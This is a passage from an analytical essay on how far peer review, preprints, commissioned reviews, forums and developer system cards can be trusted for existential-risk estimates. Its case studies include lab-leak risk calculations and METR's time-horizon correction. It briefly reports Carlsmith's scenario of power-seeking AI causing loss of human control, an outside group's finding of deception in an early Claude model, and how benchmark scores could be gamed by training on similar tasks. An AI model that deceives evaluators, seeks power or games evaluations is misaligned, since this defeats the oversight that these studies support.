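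A low acceptance rate doesn't by itself make acceptance better evidence that a paper is sound. A journal that accepts 8% of sound papers and 2% of unsound ones is four times as likely to accept a sound paper as an unsound one. A journal that accepts far more papers can have the same ratio, so acceptance there is equally good evidence, and it rejects much less good work.

Authors can also send a rejected paper to another journal. If they always do so, up to five journals in all, and each journal has the same acceptance rates, 92% of sound papers and 41% of unsound ones will be published somewhere. A sound paper is then only about 2.3 times as likely to be published as an unsound one, and the reader who started at 50% should move only to 69%. This assumes that the journals decide independently and that authors correct nothing between attempts.

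The ratio also depends on what "sound" means. Reviewers may be good at telling a valid calculation from an invalid one but unable to tell whether a stated probability of extinction is within a factor of ten of the truth, because they know no more about it than the authors do. If "sound" means accurate to that degree, the ratio could be close to 1, even at an excellent journal.

### Two committees for the same papers

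NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. In 2014 the conference's programme chairs chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 10% of a much larger pool, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the results of both:

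| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

Different reviewers would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The decisions were still far from random. In 2021, a paper had a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it.

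These figures allow a rough guess at a likelihood ratio. If a quarter of the submissions had some quality that reviewers look for, and committees accepted 65% of those papers and 8.5% of the rest, the results would almost exactly match those of 2021. The ratio would then be between 7 and 8. But the figure of a quarter is an assumption, and the quality might be soundness, novelty or good writing.

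Most of the disagreement doesn't seem to have been about errors. Of the 203 papers on which the 2021 committees disagreed, the chairs rejected only four because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Reviewers differed mainly over which papers were good enough, and they disagreed more when selection was stricter. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists.

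Cortes and Lawrence later followed up the 2014 papers and found that reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but that higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this fits the view that peer review is more useful for filtering out the worst work than for ranking the rest.

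### What changes between preprint and publication

Another way to measure what review adds is to compare preprints with the versions that journals later publish. Brierley and colleagues did this for biomedical papers from the first months of COVID-19 in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (2022). The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of other papers, and most of these changes did not alter the main finding. Carneiro and colleagues (2020) scored biomedical papers on whether they reported items such as sample sizes and statistical methods. The published versions scored about five percentage points higher than their preprints.

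Both results suggest that review changes most papers only a little, but they don't account for the papers that review keeps from being published. A preprint that every journal rejects has no published version, so it can't be included in a comparison of preprints with their published versions. Neither study tested whether the conclusions were true. Authors may also have written their preprints more carefully because they expected review.

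### Reviews and papers written with AI

Some reviewers now have language models write their reviews. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and Pangram has a commercial interest in finding AI-written text, but even half that figure would be a large share.

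AI can also help people review better. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues offered reviewers automated feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. The study did not show that the reviewers caught more errors.

AI-written papers have passed review too. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three fully AI-generated papers to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' consent, and one scored high enough for acceptance. In January 2026 GPTZero, another detection company, reported about a hundred invented citations in about fifty papers that NeurIPS had accepted. An invented citation doesn't make a result false, but anyone who looked it up would have found that the source didn't exist. If AI makes unsound papers look more competent,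 journals will accept more of them. In the example above, raising the acceptance rate for unsound papers from 10% to 20% would cut the likelihood ratio from 4 to 2.

### Two estimates of one laboratory risk

The dispute over influenza began when Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and others altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics called this gain-of-function research and feared that an altered virus might escape. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work. In December, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause by multiplying the chance of an accidental infection by the chance that it would spread around the world.

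They took the first factor from accident records for high-containment laboratories. American laboratories had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. A US government institute had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. For the second factor they used 5% to 60%, from models of how influenza spreads. Multiplying the two factors gave 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

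In his January paper, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier multiplied the same two factors for his own laboratory and got at most 3 in a trillion per person per year. Calculated per worker, the two results differ by a factor of about two billion. The table breaks down this difference by the choices that produced it.

| Fouchier's choice | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
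| Use records per person with access, not per hour worked | about 170 times |
| Count only infections with viruses (there were none, so he used "less than one" instead of four) | 4 times |
| Allow for better equipment, training and staff | 10 times |
| Allow for vaccination of staff | 3 times |
| Allow for antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 times |
| Assume that an infected worker sheds less virus | 100 times |
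| Assume quarantine after any exposure | 100 times |
| Assume that a virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 times |

Ten people had access to Fouchier's laboratory. If both sides count per laboratory, the gap in the first row shrinks to a factor of about 3 and the total gap to a factor of about 40 million, which matches the seven orders of magnitude that Beard and colleagues report. Three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, together account for a factor of 100,000 in that total.

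Fouchier gave reasons for each of them. For instance, an adult normally meets about 100 people in five days, and quarantine would reduce this to one or none. These reasons support expecting some reduction, but they don't measure its size.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, challenged nearly every row. One objection was purely statistical. If no infection occurs in *n* laboratory-years, the true rate need not be below 1/*n*. The highest rate *p* that fits the record at the usual 95% level satisfies

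(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

For 2,044 laboratory-years this gives 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Even that bound is too low, because the 2,044 years include laboratories that worked on bacteria or at other containment levels.

They also pointed out that many workers in the accident records already had vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier had partly counted these protections twice. They thought vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Treatment and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure, and in three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of the containment laboratory believing it was harmless.

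This last objection seems the most damaging. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed and spreads as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed. Treatment and quarantine then can't reduce the overall chance of spread by more than a factor of ten, however well they work in the other nine cases. Fouchier claimed two reductions by a factor of 100, which together make a factor of 10,000.

Lipsitch and Inglesby made the stronger argument, but this doesn't show that their figure is right. They had listed reasons why it might be too high, including that most such work takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards and that a virus that spreads in ferrets may not spread in people. Fouchier was right that his laboratory differed from the ordinary ones their data came from.

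### Why review did not settle it

mBio labelled Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation a guest editorial, Fouchier's piece a letter to the editor and the response an author reply, so none of the three was an ordinary research article. Journals often leave such pieces to an editor's judgement, and the labels don't show whether any outside specialist checked the numbers. The case is therefore a poor test of what full peer review can do, but a better one of what readers can infer from a journal's name. When Lipsitch and Inglesby sent their piece to the government's biosecurity advisers, they described it as an article that mBio had accepted.

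A careful referee could have caught the statistical mistake and the double counting, and correcting them would have changed the result by perhaps a factor of a hundred. To correct the larger assumptions, a referee would have needed to know how often exposures go unnoticed and how well quarantine works after a laboratory accident, and nobody had good data on either.

Criticism after publication had some effect. mBio printed the reply on the same day as Fouchier's letter. In April, Fouchier (2015) answered another critic in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*. He accepted that the factor of ten needed further analysis, that vaccines weren't readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety equipment couldn't stop somebody from deliberately removing a virus, but he did not offer a new estimate.

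The US government then gave Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract for a much larger study, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The report ran to about a thousand pages. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to comment on it and covered only one chapter in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*.

Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented Gryphon's study as a comparison between modified and natural viruses. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explained that missing data had forced them to give relative instead of absolute risks. They judged human error to be the main source of danger but found almost no measurements of it from biological laboratories, so they borrowed rates from industries such as aerospace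 and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and apparently didn't know how many high-containment laboratories it had. These gaps in the data are a reason to be cautious about the absolute figures that Millett and Snyder-Beattie took from Gryphon's report.

New research improved the evidence on one disputed input. Buhnerkempe and colleagues found that the spread of influenza subtypes among ferrets explained 66% of the variation in the same subtypes' spread among people. Ferret experiments are therefore an informative but far from perfect guide to human risk. But the question of how well ferret results apply to people accounted for only a factor of two in Fouchier's calculation, the smallest factor in the table.

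### The case against review before publication

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), the philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright argue that journals should stop using peer review to decide what to publish. Scientists would post papers when they thought them ready, and others would criticise them afterwards. Journals could still select and recommend papers that were already public.

Heesen and Bright weigh the likely effects of abolishing peer review before publication on scientists' behaviour. Results would reach other researchers months or years earlier. Reviewers would save the time they now spend on papers that move from one journal to the next. Scientists would have less reason to please two or three referees and more reason to write something colleagues will find useful in the long run. Heesen and Bright find little evidence that review before publication sorts good work from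 bad well enough to outweigh these benefits. They conclude that, wherever the present evidence allows a confident judgement, abolition would have good or neutral effects.

The NeurIPS results only partly support them on sorting. Reviewers there disagreed mostly about merit, and reviewers can be inconsistent about merit but still reject papers with serious mistakes.

Perhaps the best reply is that review before publication gives an unknown author a few readers who have agreed to look for faults. If everyone just posted their work, readers would probably turn first to famous names, and many other papers would get no criticism at all. Heesen and Bright consider this worry, along with the objection that outsiders need some sign of which papers to trust, and think neither outweighs the benefits of abolishing review before publication. Review may be a weaker sign than outsiders suppose, but a likelihood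 ratio of 2 or 3 is still useful to someone who can't judge the paper herself.

Fouchier's letter was criticised thoroughly after publication because it concerned a public controversy and had well-informed opponents. Most estimates of existential risk have neither advantage. Hardly anyone has a career reason to check an obscure calculation about supervolcanoes, so without review it might have no critical reader. Journals could avoid this by letting authors post papers immediately and arranging reviews afterwards, which would keep most of the speed that Heesen and Bright want.

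### What changes for existential risk

Few people are qualified to review work on existential risk, and many of them know each other. In *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduce a special journal issue, many of whose papers came from a conference organised by their own research centre in Cambridge. This is a normal way for a young field to grow, but reviewers from the same circle may all accept an assumption that an outsider would question, in which case a second reviewer's approval adds little to the first's.

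A paper on existential risk may also combine several disciplines. The special issue covers ecology, law, neuroscience, urban planning and the artificial cooling of the climate. An estimate of deaths from a nuclear winter needs a climate model, a crop model and assumptions about trade and government. Three reviewers might each approve the part they understand and trust the others on the rest, so nobody checks whether the output of one part is a suitable input for the next. An editor can reduce this problem by asking one reviewer to check only how the parts fit together.

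Reviewers seem to agree especially little about matters outside their usual work. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

In most sciences, later work can expose an error that reviewers missed, as when other researchers try the method and it fails, or a prediction turns out wrong. An estimate of the probability of extinction can't be tested in these ways, so an error may go unnoticed for decades if nobody rereads the paper. Editors also can't learn which reviewers were right about such estimates. Nobody can therefore measure whether, or by how much, reviewers are more likely to accept an accurate estimate than an inaccurate one, although this could in principle be measured for weather forecasts or drug trials.

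The chance that a paper's argument is wrong matters most when the paper gives a very low probability. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue that readers of such a paper should allow for this chance. A reader's estimate then becomes a weighted average of the published figure and the probability she would accept if the argument failed.

Suppose a reader is 99% sure that Fouchier's argument is right, and would accept Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 1 in 10,000 per laboratory per year if it is wrong. Her estimate should then be about 1 in a million, which is more than 30,000 times Fouchier's highest figure for his laboratory. For the possibility of error to add no more than his figure, she would have to put the chance of a serious mistake in his argument at about 1 in 3 million. Peer review can't justify that much confidence, because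 three reviewers often miss the same major error.

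## What can preprints, reports and community forums establish?

Much of the writing on existential risk is published outside journals. Ord published his one-in-six estimate in a book, the Forecasting Research Institute issued its tournament results as a report, and AI researchers often argue about extinction on forums. Such documents can establish that someone made a claim by a certain date. If they include the data and reasoning, readers can also check the claim. But where a claim appears rarely shows on its own whether anyone has checked it, because some forum posts get closer scrutiny than journal articles and others get none.

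### How preprints get onto a server

arXiv, a free preprint server founded in 1991, carries papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields, including many on risks from AI. Its moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, a page on the server's website, they make quick checks and do nothing if a submission looks acceptable, and the paper then goes online. They step in if a paper is in the wrong category or doesn't look like scholarly work. They can decline a paper because it lacks originality, for example, but they don't write a review for the author, and readers never learn what a moderator thought of it.

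Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions to the server nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, or more than 1,300 a day. She attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make research and writing faster. The server has tightened its rules several times since October 2025.

The first change matters most for existential risk. *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice on the server's blog, announced that review articles and position papers in the computer science category must pass peer review at a journal or conference before the server will consider them. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, authors must supply proof of acceptance. The site also reports that the server's operators had complained of receiving a very large number of such papers, many of them written with AI.

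arXiv's computer science category now requires peer review for review articles, which survey other people's work, and position papers, which argue for a view. A good deal of writing on existential risk from AI is one or the other. An essay arguing that AI could cause extinction must therefore pass peer review before it is posted there, whereas a paper reporting an experiment on a language model need not. A reader can assume that a position paper posted there in 2026 has passed peer review, but can't assume this about one from 2024.

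Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since January 2026 first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, whereas a university email address used to be enough. The requirement should keep out some fraudulent papers, but it also makes posting harder for the outsiders whose contributions Cremer and Kemp want.

In 2026 the server also spelled out that authors risk a year's suspension if they submit a paper containing unchecked output from a language model (CERN Courier, 2026). The examples 404 Media quotes include invented references and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Journals have the same problem. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives a rate of one in 2,828 for 2023, so the rate in this index of biomedical literature has risen about tenfold.

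The latest change took effect on 1 October 2026 and limits people to two new submissions a month. Boboris calls it a stopgap. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so large teams can avoid it by taking turns.

For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI, including theories about its future. The server's director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. A good paper on extinction from AI could therefore have been missing from SocArXiv for reasons unrelated to its quality.

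These rules filter out careless and mass-produced papers, but a careful author who guesses at the probability of extinction, cites real references and writes in a scholarly style would satisfy all of them.

### Checks and corrections after posting

Once a preprint is online, anyone can criticise it and its authors can post a new version. Ruslan Rust and colleagues used a language model to compare the main claims of 72,644 biomedical preprints with those in the versions later published in journals. Their abstract, available on the public review site PREreview, reports that the main claim stayed the same in 39.8% of cases, changed slightly in 50.0% and changed substantially in 10.2%. Claims became more cautious twice as often as they became more confident.

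Their study was itself a preprint, and readers reviewed it in public. One reviewer on PREreview considered the research mostly sound. Another objected that the title should have said that the study compared only abstracts. The objection is useful because the methods or stated uncertainty in the body of a paper can change a good deal while the abstract keeps its main claim.

Like the earlier comparisons by Brierley and Carneiro, the study also leaves out preprints that no journal published. *撤稿率低一半，预印本是否更可靠？* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, mentions estimates that about two thirds of preprints posted before 2017 eventually reached a journal. If that share still holds, about 60 of every 100 preprints reach a journal without a substantial change to the main claim, about 7 reach one with a substantial change, and 33 never reach one. The study has no data on those 33, which probably include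 many of the weakest.

The same news report gives retraction rates of 8.1 per 10,000 for articles that began as preprints and 18.7 per 10,000 for articles that did not. Rust and colleagues warn that the difference doesn't show that posting a preprint prevents retraction. Authors willing to show their work early may be more careful.

Preprint servers don't always note when a journal has retracted the published version of a paper. *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, an older study of three servers, identified 30 preprints whose published versions were later retracted. The servers clearly noted the retraction in 11 cases. Someone who read one of the other 19 preprints might keep citing a retracted result.

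Retraction is an imperfect form of correction, and it seldom applies to estimates of existential risk. Journals retract papers for misconduct or serious error, and a guess that later looks too high or too low is neither. Its author may publish a new number elsewhere while the old one still circulates.

### Commissioned reviews of a report

An institute can arrange a review of its own report and publish the results. Open Philanthropy did this for *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked there. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways their makers did not intend and so cause an existential catastrophe. He divided this outcome into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

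| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building advanced AI systems that make and carry out plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| The damage grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
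| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, but it is sensitive to small changes in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps and treating the sixth as certain raises it to almost 13%.

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review a draft of Carlsmith's report, and published the comments of those who agreed, with some of Carlsmith's replies. Several reviewers gave their own probabilities for the six steps. The philosopher David Thorstad's implied an overall probability of about 0.00002%, and the AI researcher Nate Soares's implied more than 77%.

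The published reviews show that well-informed people reached very different conclusions from the same argument, and at which steps they disagreed. A journal's readers would normally have learned only that the reviewers had approved the paper. The reviews are therefore good evidence about the state of the debate, though they hardly support the 5% estimate itself. They also had less power than a referee's report, since Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and none of them could stop the report from appearing.

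In 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report that his estimate had risen from 5% to more than 10%. Anyone who still quotes 5% as his view is out of date, and would discover this only by going back to the report.

### METR's correction

Critics can examine a measurement more closely than a personal probability. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a "time horizon" for each model it tests: the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Many people use METR's graph of these estimates to predict when AI will be able to do dangerous things, although it measures ability, not risk.

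METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths, records which ones it completes, and fits a logistic curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%.

In March 2026, METR (2026) explained a mistake in its use of regularisation that it had recently corrected. Regularisation is a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following random variation too closely, but too strong a penalty can make the curve too flat. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon would be 4 hours if *b* = 1, but about 3.2 hours on a steeper curve with *b* = 1.2. METR's correction was of a similar size, reducing the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models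 by less.

This hardly changes the overall trend. In January, before the correction, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

METR had already reported much larger uncertainties. In January METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A week later METR (2026) narrowed the interval by increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had measured how long people take on only five of those 31 long tasks, and estimated the times for the rest. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the tasks are becoming too easy for the best models, which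 makes those models hard to measure.

Outsiders raised other problems, mostly on blogs and forums. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training it on similar tasks, perhaps without intending to. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that the programming tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

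METR's researchers have answered some of this criticism where it appeared. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is a critical post by someone who helped create the tasks. In a reply under the post, one of the original paper's authors explained that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks it could while keeping acceptable error bars.

In this case a report and a few forum posts provided more scrutiny than most journal articles receive. METR released enough data for other people to refit the curve, and disclosed a mistake that had made recent models look more capable than they were. But only new measurements, not another refit, could show whether the tasks resemble real work or whether the people METR timed were typical.

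### What a developer reports about its own model

AI developers publish a system card with many new models, describing the model's abilities, the safety tests and the safeguards. The developer has a product to sell, and it usually chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. Outsiders often can't repeat the tests because they lack access to early versions of the model or to versions without safeguards.

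A reassuring system card is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer would publish one in 95% of cases if its model were safe and in 70% if it were dangerous (these rates are invented). A reassuring card should then multiply the odds that the model is safe by only about 1.4. The remaining cards contain a serious warning and would appear in 5% of cases if the model were safe and 30% if it were dangerous, so a warning should multiply the odds of danger by 6.

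Developers sometimes publish warnings about their own models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version. This disclosure is largely credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent it. Anthropic also said it had since mostly fixed the underlying problem, but that claim warrants more caution because it helps the company and rests mainly on its own tests.

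Even an accurate system card covers only what the tests measured. A model that failed to help with a dangerous experiment during testing might have helped if the testers had asked differently. Developers can reduce this problem by letting outside evaluators choose some of the tests and publish the results without needing the company's approval.

### Votes and reviews on forums

On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, moderators look at a new user's first contributions, while established users post directly. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and users earn points called karma from these votes. Votes from users with more karma can count for more. Since 2022, readers have also been able to vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

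A high score on a forum post shows that many established members liked it. Posts get these scores within days, usually before anyone has had time to repeat a calculation. Members also tend to vote for posts that make the same assumptions they do. The comments are more informative, because a single reader who finds an arithmetical error refutes the calculation, however many votes the post received.

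LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write reviews of them and vote on which were most valuable. Journals rarely ask anyone to judge an article again a year later, although by then it is often clearer whether an idea was useful. The review can't do much to check an estimated probability of extinction, because one more year of survival provides almost no evidence about it. The nominators, reviewers and voters also all come from the same community.

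Only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research on AI safety. In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perez tried a form of peer review there. They asked members to suggest posts, examined a few at length and published the reviews on the forum under their own names. One of the posts was Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", about what people could build with the AI techniques of 2020 and a trillion times as much computing power. Readers could see the post, the review and the author's replies together.

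This was effective criticism, but it depended on a few people willing to spend weeks on other people's posts. More recently, the organisers of the ILIAD conferences on AI alignment have started proceedings meant to bridge the gap between the forum and academic journals. Forum authors who want careful readers now have more places to find them than in 2021, though few of those places are outside the field.

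### A community that checks itself

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They examine its online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read an argument on a forum, get career advice from people who accept it, and then win a prize or a research post for developing it further.

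If the forum's readers, the forecasters and the prize judges all learned the argument from the same few writers, their agreement is close to a single opinion. Counting them as separate sources could make a belief look better supported than it is.

Ahmed and colleagues describe how members of the community recruit, fund and persuade one another. They don't test predictions against results, so their study can't show that the community's claims are false. Other young fields also have their own donors, meetings and favourite texts. The reasonable response is to look for people who examined an argument without depending on the community for work or friends.

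### Two failures of citation

Weak checks at publication do less harm if later authors read the original source and find out what specialists think of it. Beard and colleagues describe two cases in which existential-risk researchers apparently did not do this.

The Great Filter argument starts from the absence of any sign of other civilisations. If life often begins on other planets, something must usually stop it from spreading through space, and that obstacle may still lie ahead of us. Several authors cite Pisani's working paper, "The Fermi Paradox: Three Models", as having turned this argument into a probability of extinction, but the paper is unpublished and no longer available. Beard and colleagues knew of no other work that used the argument to quantify existential risk.

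A reader who follows the citations therefore finds no calculation. Pisani's calculation may have been excellent, but nobody can now check its assumptions or confirm that later authors quoted it correctly. Each new citation makes the figure look better supported without adding any evidence. A preprint server would have kept a permanent copy, which is useful even when nobody has reviewed the paper.

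Many existential-risk researchers make a different mistake when they cite Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt. The source exists and readers can check it, but volcanologists often consider the figure pessimistic. Someone could read Decker's work carefully and not learn this, because the disagreement is in the rest of the volcanological literature.

Volcanologists' own estimates have also changed. A 2004 estimate put the average interval between the largest eruptions at 45,000 years or more, but in 2018 Jonathan Rougier and colleagues put it at about 17,000 years. A high rate may therefore turn out to be right. Citing Decker alone still misleads readers, because they can't tell that specialists disagree about the rate.

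### What a database search misses

Researchers who want to avoid such mistakes may begin by searching a database of scholarly publications, but the results depend heavily on the search terms. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that contained "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They stress that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger. A volcanologist who estimates eruption rates need not use either phrase, so this search could find many papers that cite Decker and miss the ones that disagree with him.

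The search also found unrelated documents, such as papers on the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient. To remove them, Jehn and colleagues grouped documents that cited the same works. They discarded documents that shared no references with the main group or had only very weak links to it, along with groups of five or fewer documents.

This is a sensible way to map a research community, but it can exclude people who come to the subject from other fields. An engineer who writes about the collapse of power grids and cites only other engineers would share no references with the main group. Jehn and colleagues knew of this problem, so they checked the unconnected documents by hand and restored a few they considered important.

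Researchers found about 150 documents a year on global catastrophic and existential risk, many of them by a small set of authors. The ten remaining groups covered subjects from AI and pandemics to food security. But a catalogue of scholarly works will miss much of what people write on forums, where some of the main arguments about AI first appeared.

Reviewers can search the forums too. *Solving the Right Problem*, by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, is an ongoing systematic review of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The team took its first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, and asks experts to suggest others, including websites and blog posts. Each document must be open to the public and have an identifiable author and a stable address, which would exclude Pisani's working paper.

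The wider search will find more arguments, but many will have had no formal review, so the team has to judge their quality itself. Counting documents would be a mistake, because ten blog posts may repeat one scenario. This matters less for a list of possible threats than for a probability estimate, because a scenario needs to appear only once to be included in the list.

### When authors withhold evidence

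No search will find evidence that people deliberately keep private. Withholding it can be justified when publication would give real help to someone who wants to cause a disaster and could not easily get that help elsewhere. The case is strongest for practical details, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious, which most readers don't need in order to understand the risk.

The ferret experiments on H5N1 bird flu show how hard it is to judge whether to withhold research details. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that two journals leave out details of the experiments by Fouchier's group and another team. Opponents argued that scientists needed those details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, and both papers were published in full that year.

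Secrecy also affects estimates of risk. The organisers of the Persuasion Tournament kept engineered pathogens out of the team debates, so participants could not criticise the superforecasters' 0.01% estimate for extinction from these pathogens as they did the superforecasters' other estimates. The estimate may be far too low because participants did not know what was possible, or it may be about right.

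A specialist who knows an easy way to make a weapon will keep quiet about it, and so will one who knows why most attempts fail, since that knowledge would help the next attacker. The public record can therefore make an attack look either harder or easier than it is, so a reader can't correct for the withheld evidence by assuming that it always points towards greater danger.

Claims of secret evidence are also easy to abuse, because an author with a weak case could say that she has alarming information she can't share, and readers would have to trust her. Organisers can ask an independent specialist to examine the material in confidence and report publicly whether it supports the claim. Authors can also give two probabilities, one based on everything they know and one based only on what they have published. If the first is 3% and the second 0.1%, readers can see that nearly all of the estimate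 depends on material they can't examine.

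## Should the place of publication decide how much a claim counts?

Many readers who can't examine a claim themselves judge it by where it was published. Some researchers on existential risk approve of this, because independent reviewers can reject a journal article, unlike a blog post. Others prefer to judge a claim by who wrote it and who checked it. Organisations that assess evidence for governments have to turn such views into rules about which sources their authors may use. The United Nations' climate panel had such rules in 2007, when it published a badly sourced claim about Himalayan glaciers.

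### Reviewers, authors and channels

David Thorstad, the philosopher whose review of Carlsmith's report implied a tiny risk, argued in 2023 that effective altruists publish too much of their research without peer review. At a good journal, he wrote, the reviewers are anonymous specialists with no tie to the author's movement, and editors can reject a paper on their advice. On a forum, readers comment after publication, and few of them have training in the subject. He asked whether scholarly work should get more deference than posts by untrained authors. He holds his own writing to the same standard. He spends about four hours on a blog post and about four months on a paper, and he advised his blog's readers to consult the academic literature on peer review instead.

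Thorstad doesn't think commissioned reviews are an adequate substitute. Open Philanthropy tells authors who their reviewers are, and reviewers who want to stay on good terms with authors and funders have reason to soften their criticism, especially if it will be public. He had also never heard of the foundation scrapping a report after bad reviews. His own public, signed review is a partial counterexample, since he put the risk about 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith did, but it doesn't show that the other reviewers were equally frank.

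Thorstad cites Li and Agha's study of American medical research grants and Card and DellaVigna's study of four leading economics journals as evidence that peer review works. In both, work that reviewers rated more highly later received more citations. This shows that reviewers can predict what other academics will use, but use is only loosely connected with accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence followed up NeurIPS papers and found no such correlation among those accepted. Thorstad also cites a survey in which 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, but they aren't the best judges of it because they have built their careers within that system.

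A commenter whom Futerman addresses as John thinks that who wrote a text explains much of the variation in quality, wherever the text appears. He would trust a report with paid expert reviewers, or a blog post by someone like Ord, over the median peer-reviewed study on the same subject. He complains that reviewers don't usually check the mathematics and that politics and seniority influence editors, and he thinks readers should ignore some academic fields altogether.

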